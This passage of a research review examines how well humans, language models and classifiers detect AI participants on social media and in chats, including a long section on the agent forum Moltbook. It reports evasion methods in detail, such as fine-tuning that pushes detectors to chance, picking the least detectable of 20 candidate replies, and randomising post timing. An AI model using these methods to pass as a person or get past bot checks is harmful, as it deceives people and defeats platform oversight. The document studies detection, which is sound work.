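In TuringHotel, players who struggled to find the AI would have done worse if they had asked another AI for help. The models' accuracy on individual labels was 0.469, slightly below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, and they labeled too many participants as human.

Schumacher and colleagues gave DoppelBot transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B and asked whether each player was human. The models' F1 scores for finding humans ranged from 0.58 to 0.68, and only three of the 18 scores were above the 0.65 that answering "human" every time would earn. The models were therefore of little practical use, though they may still have had some ability, because F1 rewards a constant answer. Reading two or three rounds instead of one didn't reliably help them. The pupils' 86.7% is a share of correct votes, so it isn't on the same scale as these F1 scores,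 although Schumacher and colleagues compare them.

All these judges were small models, and a small model also did badly in another study. When Hager and colleagues had models pick the human from pairs of Turing-test transcripts, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 45% to 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. The much larger Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, whether or not it could reason at length before answering.

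The newest models are better still at detecting AI writing, at least with long texts. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at distinguishing AI-written from human-written text rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger set of documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written English texts.

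Those documents averaged 751 words, whereas a DoppelBot pupil wrote perhaps 30 words per game, in about 18 messages of fewer than nine characters each. The doubles wrote about twice as much, and a judge who can compare six players in the same chat has more evidence than one with a single text. Schumacher and colleagues share their transcripts with researchers who have ethics approval, who could test whether current models do better on them than GPT-4o-mini did.

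## Classifiers tested on social media replies written to imitate real users

The classifier that picked out the AI in 95% of the three-person task chats had trained on other chats with nearly identical agents. It might do worse against a model that copies one particular person, or one whose developer sends only the messages least likely to give it away. Several research teams have tested such cases on social media replies, which are short and informal like group chat. Classifiers still beat guessing by a wide margin when they can train on replies from the same model, but their accuracy can fall to chance when they can't.

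### Nine models imitate real users

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answer real posts in place of a particular user. They used 250 users from X and 492 from Reddit's r/politics forum, with 20 replies each, plus 59 "users" from Bluesky that are actually clusters of similar accounts. Eight of the models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. All are far weaker than the best current models.

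The main detector was BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. Pagan and colleagues mixed a model's replies with an equal number of human ones, trained BERT on part of the mixture and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

BERT's output doesn't show why it classified a reply as it did, so the researchers added two methods that are easier to interpret. One was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a reply through a series of simple tests, such as whether it has more than 15 words. The features included reply length, word length, emojis, hashtags, sentiment and a toxicity score, which measures how abusive a text is. The other method was Empath, a program that measures how much of a text relates to each of 194 topics and emotions, such as politics or affection.

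In the first test, each model received a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from a sample of the user's earlier replies. BERT's accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform, and it was lowest on X.

The prompt may have made the generated replies easier for BERT to detect, because it specified one-sentence replies while real users could write as much as they liked. Word count was one of the random forest's most useful features on Bluesky and Reddit, and some of the difference in length between generated and real replies could come from that instruction.

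### From a plain request to fine-tuning

Pagan and colleagues then compared five set-ups, each building on the one before. The last uses fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on examples of the writing it should produce.

| Set-up | What it adds | Change in BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Only a request for a short reply | Starting point |
| Persona | A description of the user's interests and style | None, or a slight rise |
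| Style examples | Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down 2 to 6 points |
| Retrieved context | Related posts from the user's past | Down 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on users' replies | Down for some models, up for others |

The persona description failed here, although a persona prompt doubled the rate at which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in the three-party Turing test. The Turing test prompt, however, consisted largely of concrete rules, such as leaving out full stops and writing fewer than five words. A description of someone as sarcastic and interested in tax policy gives the model less to imitate than ten of that person's real replies, because it doesn't show how that person is sarcastic.

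General instructions not to sound like AI can also fail to make a model's text harder for human readers to spot. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers spotted 44.6% of the posts that a model had altered under such instructions, compared with 38.7% when the prompt simply asked the model to refine the post.

For most models, the best of the five set-ups lowered BERT's accuracy by about ten points compared with the persona alone, and by 15 to 20 points at most. That set-up usually included the style examples and retrieved context. Base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not tuned to behave as assistants, were the hardest to detect. BERT identified their replies with 75% to 85% accuracy. Pagan and colleagues suggest that assistant training gives a model regular patterns of style that a classifier can learn.

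A larger model didn't help. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than the 8-billion version, and sometimes easier.

### Keeping the least detectable of 20 replies

In the last step, each model generated 20 candidate replies to every post, and a random forest picked the one that looked most human. The random forest was trained on replies from users other than those being imitated. BERT remained the final test, so the replies had to fool a different detector from the one that chose them.

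Selection typically lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, and by more than 15 on replies from the Apertus model. Pagan and colleagues put the final accuracy at 70% to 80%, and no model got it down to 50%. A developer could use the same method in a live chat, since generating 20 short candidates takes little compute and people expect a delay before a reply.

The researchers also checked whether the models' replies meant the same as the users' real replies. They used embeddings to calculate the cosine similarity between each generated reply and the real one. This is close to 1 when the two have the same meaning and around 0 when they are unrelated. For comparison, they tried picking the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply. The table shows the median similarities.

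| Method | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best set-up, most human-looking candidate | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best set-up, candidate closest in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The most human-looking replies were slightly further in meaning from what the user had said than the replies from the persona set-up. The candidate replies closest in meaning to what the user had said were not consistently harder to detect than unselected ones. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching a person's meaning are competing goals.

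The evidence that the two goals compete is rather weak. The two selection methods picked the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, and chance would give 5%. If the goals competed, the overlap should be below chance. They look more like unrelated properties, so selecting for one doesn't affect the other. The last row of the table also requires the user's real reply, which an impostor wouldn't have.

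The trade-off hardly matters for most AI participants. Strangers in a group chat don't know what a particular person would have said, so a reply only has to fit the conversation. It matters more when a model impersonates someone the others know well, as in DoppelBot, and it matters a lot to social scientists who want to use models as stand-ins for real people.

### The cues that survived

Better prompting removed many of the obvious stylometric cues. Hashtags and emojis, which had been among the best clues on X, lost most of their importance. Models had commonly differed from people on X in 15 or 20 Empath categories. That number fell to seven, and only three models still showed differences there.

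Toxicity and emotion were harder to imitate. Toxicity rose into the random forest's top three features on X and Reddit, presumably because models write less abusively than people who argue about politics. Models also still differed from people in positive emotion on Bluesky and X, and in negative emotion on Reddit. Average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. These rankings are relative, so a feature can rise simply because others have stopped distinguishing models from people.

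Toxicity would be a less useful cue in a family chat or a work channel, where few people insult each other. Using it would also make consistently polite people more likely to be mistaken for AI.

### A stronger effect from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning had mixed results for Pagan and colleagues, but Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) found in *When Detection Fails* that it was by far the most effective way to evade detection. They collected 11,000 tweets on 11 divisive topics, such as abortion and Brexit, all written before March 2022. GPT-4o summarised each tweet's topic and stance, and four models wrote new tweets from the summaries. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets, which cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours.

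The table compares two detectors on equal numbers of human and AI tweets. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the first, a version of RoBERTa, which is a close relative of BERT, on tweets from the same model it had to detect. The table shows its results after training on 2,000 tweets. The second is GPTZero, a commercial detector, which they used without modification.

| Model | RoBERTa, ordinary model | RoBERTa, fine-tuned model | GPTZero, ordinary model | GPTZero, fine-tuned model |
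|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

GPTZero's 94.5% accuracy on ordinary GPT-4o means that it recognised at least 89% of the human tweets as human. If the human tweets were much the same in both tests, its 49.4% accuracy after fine-tuning means that it caught at most about one in ten of the AI tweets and labelled nearly everything human.

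The tweets show why. Ordinary GPT-4o used far more emojis than people and wrote longer tweets, and fine-tuning almost eliminated both differences. After fine-tuning, it went from using too many hashtags to too few.

Dawkins and colleagues also showed GPT-4o's tweets to 250 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. People were 61.2% accurate on the ordinary model's tweets and 53.9% accurate on the fine-tuned model's. People and classifiers judged the same kind of text, so the comparison is fairer than most. The trained classifier was more accurate than people in both cases, but fine-tuning cut its lead from 39 percentage points to 18.

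### Why the two studies disagree

Pagan and colleagues conclude that models remain clearly distinguishable from people on social media, while Dawkins and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model as virtually undetectable in practice. Yet when the detector had trained on the same model's posts, the two studies found similar accuracy against the best imitations, 70% to 80% in one and 72% to 84% in the other. Dawkins and colleagues are more pessimistic mainly because they also tested detectors that had not trained on the model's posts, which Pagan and colleagues did not do.

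The choice of models may explain why fine-tuning worked so much better for Dawkins and colleagues. Access to examples can't explain the difference, because the detectors had matching examples in both studies. All four models in *When Detection Fails* had been through assistant training, and assistant models also gained the most from fine-tuning in Pagan and colleagues' study. Base models, which often became easier to detect, have fewer assistant habits to lose.

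The models also had different information in their prompts before fine-tuning. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models that otherwise had only a summary to work from. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, when the prompt already included ten of the user's replies and related posts, so fine-tuning had less to improve. Fine-tuning both kinds of model with and without examples in the prompt would show which difference matters more.

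### Detecting an unfamiliar model

Someone trying to detect an AI participant usually doesn't know which model is behind it and has no labelled examples of its writing. Dawkins and colleagues tested this case by training RoBERTa on text from one model and testing it on text from another.

Ordinary models' tweets are similar enough that a detector trained on one model works fairly well on another. A detector trained on GPT-4o's tweets was 94.4% accurate on Llama-3-8B's. But detectors trained on ordinary models were only 50% to 56% accurate on fine-tuned ones, even when the fine-tuned model was a version of the model they were trained on.

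Detectors did much better when trained on output from a different fine-tuned model. Against fine-tuned GPT-4o, a detector trained on fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 68.4%, compared with 71.9% for one trained on fine-tuned GPT-4o itself. For one of the small Llama models, training on a sister model's tweets instead lowered accuracy by about eight points. Dawkins and colleagues take these losses as evidence that detection isn't feasible without the exact model. That seems too strong, since detectors trained on a different fine-tuned model kept most of their accuracy. However, all their models were fine-tuned on the same set of tweets, and a real impostor would probably use other data.

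Training a detector on realistic imitations may be a sensible defence. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) produced about 264,000 pairs of real and imitated Reddit and Telegram messages in 17 languages. The models writing the imitations received a persona, a target length and, in half the cases, the user's behaviour in five similar threads. The best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on users it hadn't seen in training. Its AUC was 0.95 on imitations written with the extra threads, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88% under the usual normal-curve assumptions.

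That is well above the 70% to 80% that Pagan and colleagues report. Their models had more help, including selection from 20 candidate replies, but their classifier was also trained on far less data, only about 5,000 AI replies per model on X. Some of their models' success at evading detection may be due to an undertrained classifier.

Real bots were harder to detect. When Trokhymovych and colleagues tested the detectors on single tweets from Fox8-23, a collection of tweets by AI-run Twitter accounts and ordinary users, the best AUC fell to 0.72. Detectors from other projects did worse, including one that scored 0.97 on the kind of data it had trained on but 0.58 on Fox8-23. The platform can matter as well as the model. *CrisisFake* (2026) cites a comparison of five social networks in which a detector's success depended on which network its training posts came from.

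### Why short messages are hard to classify

A detector has to add up many weak clues, and a four-word message contains hardly any. For example, Pangram (2025), a company that sells an AI detector, found the word "delve" nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing, but anyone might use it once.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out how much text a detector needs. They consider detectors that give each token (a word or part of a word) a score and average the scores over the passage. The average varies less from passage to passage as the text gets longer, so human and AI texts overlap less. The number of tokens needed is

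n = (1 ÷ ρ) × ((z(1 − F) × σ₀ + z(H) × σ₁) ÷ (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here H is the desired hit rate and F is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The average token score is μ₀ in human text and μ₁ in AI text, with spreads σ₀ and σ₁. Neighbouring tokens provide partly overlapping evidence, which ρ, between 0 and 1, corrects for. Because the gap between the average scores is squared, the detector needs four times as much text if a model halves that gap.

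Janga and Zhan estimate that one simple detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI texts with a 5% false alarm rate. That is roughly 800 words, or 200 messages of the length people wrote in the Mafia games.

They also tested Binoculars, a stronger detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. Given 200 tokens, it caught 59% of AI passages and wrongly flagged 7% of human ones, a d′ of about 1.7. Given ten tokens, it caught 11% and wrongly flagged 6%, a d′ of about 0.3. The passages came from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, so the figures for chat could be quite different.

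A detector set up for long texts can also wrongly flag short human texts as AI-written. Average scores vary more among short human passages, so more of them cross a fixed threshold by chance. When Janga and Zhan chose a Binoculars threshold on 200-token passages and applied it to ten-token ones, Binoculars flagged 29% of the human texts. Two other detectors flagged fewer than 2% but missed nearly all the AI texts. Janga and Zhan recommend setting a separate threshold for each length and giving no verdict when the text is too short.

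Other kinds of detector have the same weakness. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened essays from about 300 words to 50, and every detector became less accurate. But training on the right kind of text helps. On messages of up to 50 characters, the best detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.62 for Binoculars.

### Pooling a participant's messages

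Members of a group chat see who wrote each message, so a detector can classify a participant using all of their messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues did this by averaging the detector's scores for each account. On Fox8-23, one detector's AUC rose from 0.72 for single tweets to about 0.97 with 20 tweets per account, and to 0.99 with all of each account's tweets.

If each tweet gave independent evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of tweets. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a d′ of 0.82, so 20 tweets should give a d′ of about 3.7 and an AUC above 0.99. The actual AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of only about 2.7, probably because a person's tweets resemble each other. If someone's writing looks like AI in one tweet, it will probably look like AI in the next, so averaging across their tweets can't correct the error.

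The method's results on Fox8-23 probably overstate how well it detects bots. The dataset's creators found the bots because some of their tweets revealed that a language model was writing them, and the tweets date from 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that current bots may be much harder to detect.

Pooling texts also helps detect AI writing that has been deliberately disguised. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) built a system that rewrites AI text in a chosen person's style. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, they found that detectors failed on single texts, but their accuracy recovered when they had several from the same source.

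Pagan and colleagues classified each reply separately, although they had 20 from each imitated user. If each reply provided independent evidence, a classifier that was 75% accurate on one reply would be about 93% accurate on five. The real gain would be smaller, but the 70% to 80% accuracy they report still underestimates how well a classifier could identify an AI participant that posts regularly.

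### Commercial detectors on chat

Commercial detectors work very well on long documents. On those used by Desai and colleagues, Pangram's version 4.1 matched Gemini 4 Carbon's 97% hit rate and flagged none of the English human-written texts. But Pangram said in 2025 that it needed at least 50 words to give a verdict, which is more than a DoppelBot pupil wrote in a whole game.

The evidence on shorter texts is mixed. According to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Pangram's error rates stayed close to zero even on passages of 50 words or fewer. But *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) says Pangram works best on texts with complete sentences and more than 100 words, and it leaves out samples shorter than 70 tokens. A short passage of ordinary prose may be easier to judge than the same number of words in chat fragments. Pangram says version 3.2 of its detector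 reduced the rate of missed AI posts by 17% on short social media text, but the comparison in its announcement doesn't include chat.

The most relevant result is still GPTZero's 89% on the pairs of Turing-test transcripts that Hager and colleagues used. GPTZero had several messages from each witness, and exactly one witness in each pair was human. The models also weren't fine-tuned, and GPTZero's results on tweets from fine-tuned models suggest that fine-tuning matters a great deal.

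### Readers compare real and simulated Reddit threads

More text doesn't seem to help human readers in the same way. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions under the same post. One was real, and a model had written every comment in the other. The readers picked the real discussion 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is a d′ of about 0.4 for a choice between two candidates.

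The researchers copied the structure of each real discussion, including who replied to whom, and told the model roughly how many words each comment should have. GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B then wrote the comments one at a time, with the post and all earlier comments in the prompt. The researchers instructed the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no individual personas or examples. Readers were right 66% of the time for GPT-4o and 56% for Llama.

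Discussions had between one and 16 comments, and readers did not become reliably more accurate as the number rose. They did best with eight comments and were close to guessing with 16. Only the result for eight comments differed significantly from the result for one, and that difference could be due to chance because there were five such comparisons. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that readers may lose focus in long threads. Fatigue doesn't affect classifiers, which may be one reason why pooling helps them more than it helps people.

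To find out which cues work, the researchers analysed the explanations of the 58 readers who were right at least 80% of the time. Style came up in 82.5% of these explanations, especially formality and tone, although the paper's text and table differ on which was more common. About half the explanations mentioned content, such as users who agreed with each other too much or explained too much. Some readers complained that the AI comments were too long, even though the models had been told to match the length of the human comments.

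These 58 people may not have been especially good at the task. Each reader judged about six pairs, so scoring 80% meant getting at least five right. If all 203 readers had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 51 would reach that score by luck. The 58 readers' explanations are therefore only slightly better evidence about useful cues than the other readers' explanations.

Excessive agreement would also be harder to notice in an ordinary group chat, where a single AI participant that agrees with everybody might just seem friendly. In the simulated threads, one model played every user, so readers could see all of them being agreeable at once.

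## Moltbook and the use of posting rhythm to tell people from agents

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents. It opened in January 2026 as a close copy of Reddit, with topic forums, threaded comments and votes. Its rules let people read but not post. Meta bought it about six weeks later, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) count over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

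Every account on Moltbook claimed to be an AI agent, but people could still influence what appeared there. An owner could tell an agent what to post, and for a few days a security hole let anyone post directly as any agent. This reversed the usual question, and many readers wanted to know which posts a person was behind, because agents on the site had seemingly claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the times of the posts to try to find out how much of this the agents had done by themselves.

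### The heartbeat and the regularity ratio

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that regularly prompts the agent to work through a list of tasks. Moltbook's original installation instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, had the agent add Moltbook to that list. If at least four hours had passed since its last check, the agent was to download the site's current instructions and follow them. It would then read the feed, decide whether to post or comment, and wait for the next heartbeat.

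Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent whenever they feel like it will break the rhythm. To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation, a standard statistic that works here as a regularity ratio:

ratio = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Dividing the standard deviation by the average allows comparison between an author who posts every hour and one who posts every day. Suppose the gaps between one author's posts are 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes. The average is 30 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the ratio is about 0.02. If another author's gaps are 2, 5, 90, 600 and 3 minutes, the average is 140, the standard deviation is about 232, and the ratio is about 1.7.

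Li counted only posts, not comments, because agents may comment at any time in response to somebody else. Li also excluded gaps of less than a second between posts and authors with fewer than five posts. This left 9,838 of the 55,932 authors active in the site's first two weeks.

| Ratio | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
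| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-prompted | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-prompted | 1,665 | 16.9% |

On this reading, people were prompting 54.8% of the authors, and only 15.3% were acting autonomously.

Li had no list of authors known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so Li could not check the labels directly and looked for other signs of human involvement instead. Li searched the posts for advertising, phrases suggesting that the agent had completed a task, and forced talk about being an AI. Li also checked the owners' accounts on X, for example to see whether they had any followers. Neither set of signs was associated with the ratio. Both scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one, and chance could easily produce either result.

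Li concludes that timing, content and ownership measure different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner could set up an agent to advertise on a regular schedule. But Li chose these checks because they should have correlated with human influence, and they would also show no correlation with the ratio if it didn't measure human influence at all.

### Why an agent left alone can look irregular

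A regular heartbeat produces regular posts only if the agent posts nearly every time it wakes. Moltbook's agents decided at each check whether they had anything to post. Suppose an agent posts with probability p at each check, independently of what it did before. The wait until its next post averages 1/p checks, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p checks. Dividing the second by the first gives

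ratio = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its checks therefore has a ratio of about 0.71, even if its timer is perfectly regular and no person intervenes. The ratio falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three out of four checks.

The agents in the three-person task chats worked almost exactly this way, with a coin toss about every 25 seconds, so their ratio would also be about 0.7 and Li's rule would have classed them as unclear. The classifier caught those agents just as well without using timing.

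A coin toss alone can't raise the ratio above 1 in the long run, but two events during Li's two weeks could. One was an outage that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one gap of 44 hours would have a ratio of about 1.4. Li doesn't mention removing the outage gap when describing the method.

The other event was a change to the heartbeat. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to show that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every 30 minutes for two days would have a ratio of about 1.2. Li's rule would classify it as human-prompted even though it had only followed its instructions.

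Errors in the other direction are likely too, because five posts give only four gaps. Someone who posts at random has a ratio of 1 in the long run, but with only four gaps the ratio will fall below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation the analyst uses. With nine gaps, this happens at most 3% of the time. It isn't clear how many of the 9,838 authors had only just enough posts, but if many did, a good part of the 15.3% could be due to chance. Li found that extending the data from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, as authors who had looked regular turned out not to be. New authors then offset nearly all of that drop.

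### The shutdown as a test

Li's main evidence for the ratio comes from the shutdown. When Moltbook came back, it had reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected the first agents to return to be those whose owners were actively prompting them. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

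The 36.9% in this test doesn't match the 54.8% that Li reports for human-prompted authors elsewhere in the paper. More seriously, anyone who posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of at least 44 hours in their record. Most authors who returned within six hours would have this gap, while many of the others joined later and did not. The early returners would therefore tend to look irregular whether or not a person was prompting them.

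Li also reports that 47.9% of the authors active from February 3 to 6 looked autonomous, and attributes this to agents on a timer resuming before their owners did. The two figures cover different periods, but their explanations contradict each other. If either group returning first would support the method, the shutdown is a weak test of it.

The ratio is also weak evidence about who started Moltbook's famous stories. Li looked for the first author to post about each of six topics, including consciousness and the crustacean religion, and found that none of these authors was clearly autonomous. But only four of them had a usable ratio. If only 15.3% of authors count as autonomous, there is about a 51% chance that four authors picked at random would include none of them. There is better evidence from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks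 from AI, who Li reports traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist.

### The same ratio with the opposite meaning

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the 100 most active agents still posting or commenting in early March and found that 99 were irregular. They take irregular timing as a sign of a script that acts in bursts, not of a person, as Li does.

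Zerhoudi and colleagues are surely right about these agents, because many of the posts came faster than a person could type. The busiest agent posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and about a quarter of all the gaps in the sample were shorter than one second.

The difference between 99% and Li's 54.8% is partly due to different cut-offs. Zerhoudi and colleagues count any ratio of 0.7 or more as irregular, while Li requires more than 1.0. With the lower cut-off, somewhere between 55% and 85% of the accounts in Li's sample would count as irregular. The samples differ too, since the 100 busiest accounts on a site are likely to include its worst spammers. Those 100 accounts also come from a 40-day period, mostly after the heartbeat changed.

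But the measure matters at least as much as the sample. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, and they kept the gaps of less than a second that Li had removed. If an agent wakes exactly every 30 minutes and leaves five comments one second apart, four of every five gaps are one second long and the fifth is nearly half an hour, which gives a ratio of about 2.0. If it also publishes one post each time it wakes, its ratio for posts alone is close to 0. An agent on a perfect timer can therefore land at either end of Li's scale, depending on what the analyst counts.

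Applying Li's posts-only rule to the same 100 agents would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure, and Zerhoudi and colleagues have published their data. But it wouldn't settle what a high ratio means, because the ratio measures how uneven the gaps are, and both people and scripts can leave very uneven gaps.

Timing is more convincing as evidence that several accounts are coordinated. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to February 5, and posted nearly all of theirs on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which is hard to explain without a shared script or operator. A moderator could use this evidence on an ordinary forum, but it doesn't help detect a single AI participant in a group chat.

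On an ordinary platform, moderators would apply the ratio the other way round and suspect accounts that post too regularly. Developers can easily avoid this by randomizing posting times. A simulated typing delay wouldn't be enough, because a few seconds make no difference to gaps of several hours. A developer could also copy the gaps from a real person's posting history, which would give the agent that person's ratio. The rule might still catch agents that careless developers leave on a fixed timer.

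### Agents with recognisable styles

An agent's wording may identify it better than its schedule does. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared five Moltbook forums with the Reddit forums of the same name, such as philosophy and trading. For each site, they trained a classifier to identify which of 50 authors had written a given post or comment. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time if all 50 wrote equally often. The classifier was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit.

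Some of that gap arose because the busiest agents wrote far more than the busiest people, which gave the classifier more to learn from. But the gap remained large when Goyal and colleagues used the same number of texts from every author.

| Information given to the classifier | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Words, all texts | 89.6% | 45.8% |
| Words, 50 texts per author | 87.3% | 44.9% |
| Words, 10 texts per author | 80.0% | 30.4% |
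| Eight style features only | 48.6% | 14.7% |

The style features, such as sentence length, vocabulary range and the rate of questions, contain no information about topic, so favourite subjects can't be the only reason the agents were recognisable. Agents were also more consistent than people in some respects. A typical agent's texts varied 36% less in length than a typical person's, perhaps because an agent works from the same instructions every time.

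This doesn't mean every agent has a strong personal style. When Goyal and colleagues plotted the authors by style, most agents were bunched together and a minority were far from the rest. The classifier could have done well mainly by recognising that minority, especially if some of them repeated a template. Li reached a different conclusion by comparing the meaning of posts rather than their style, finding that an author's posts were hardly more similar to each other than unrelated texts would be.

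A consistent style could still help moderators recognise a banned AI participant that returns under a new name with the same instructions. Ten or so messages may be enough, but the moderators would need to have identified it once already, and the developer could prevent recognition by changing the instructions.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell Moltbook texts from Reddit texts, with 95.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was between 89% and 95% on forums that weren't in its training data. They warn that it tells two websites apart and may not detect AI participants on a human one. The agents on Moltbook weren't trying to pass as people, and they used 72% to 92% less slang and swearing than Reddit users. An AI participant with a persona prompt would use much more of both.

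Agents on Moltbook used fewer function words than people, as did the agents in the task chats, which had a persona prompt and used plenty of slang. On Moltbook, the rate was 26% lower in posts and 32% lower in comments. This cue may be less affected by a change of persona than slang is, although two settings are too few to be confident of that.

### What only the platform can see

Other members of a chat see when a message arrives. The platform's operator can also see how the sender typed it, how they moved the mouse and what kind of program connected to the site. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested how well such signals identify web agents, AI systems that operate a browser.

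The researchers built a website with seven pages of simple tasks, such as entering an email address or finding a hidden button. Six web agents, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each went through the pages 30 times. Thirty people did the same tasks. Three ordinary web crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically, also visited the site 30 times each. A classifier then had to identify each visitor as a person or as a specific agent or crawler.

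The researchers used four kinds of evidence. Request timing is the time between a visitor's requests for pages and files. Connection set-up covers the technical details two computers exchange before starting an encrypted connection. Headers are short pieces of information a browser sends with each request, such as its name and preferred language. Browser events include key presses, mouse movements, clicks and scrolling.

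| Evidence | Overall accuracy | F1 for recognising people |
|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| Connection set-up | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Headers | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Browser events | 100% | 1.00 |
| All four | 100% | 1.00 |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which produce no browser events. Timing was by far the weakest evidence for recognising people, though it was good at telling some of the agents apart.

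The network classifier may have scored well on people partly because it learned to recognise their laptop. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had all 30 use the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. When they removed the features most likely to identify a particular computer, the F1 score for people fell to 0.84 for connection set-up and 0.94 for headers. The score for browser events stayed at 1.00, but all the participants' mouse movements and key presses still came from that one laptop.

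Thirty people are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, because even with no mistakes in 30 visits, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The classifier had trained on other visits by the same agents to the same pages. Kang and colleagues didn't test it on new agents, new versions of old ones, or agents whose developers were trying to evade it. Several of the agents made no effort to hide. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sent headers showing that they were using a browser without a visible window, which few people do.

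The agents could be detected from browser events partly because of how they enter text. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typed each character, but an agent called Skyvern put text into a box without pressing any keys. People often paste text too, so a platform that treated text without typing as a sign of an AI would also flag people who paste links or messages written in another app.

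The opposite mistake is harder to avoid. Somebody who asks a chatbot for replies and pastes them into a group chat has an ordinary browser and connection, and human mouse movements. These signals correctly show that a person is at the computer, but an AI has written every word. If the platform checks for pasting, that person can retype the replies. Keystrokes might still reveal the copying, because retyping a finished text probably produces fewer pauses and corrections than composing one. Kang and colleagues didn't test pasting or retyping.

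Collecting this much detail also puts the human members' privacy at risk. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work that used browsing behaviour and browser details to re-identify individuals among 100,000 people, with an F1 of 0.869. A platform that records enough to catch agents in this way may be able to recognise its users when they log in under another name.

Many agents send their messages through an API, a direct connection for programs, instead of a browser, so there are no key presses or mouse movements to examine. This was true on Moltbook, where a person with an agent's login key could post through the same channel as the agent. By late February, the site hid each new post until its sender solved a maths puzzle, a sort of reversed CAPTCHA to keep people out. A person could get past it by pasting the puzzle into a chatbot. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts flagged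 as spam nearly doubled in the week after the puzzle appeared in the instructions, although Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time.

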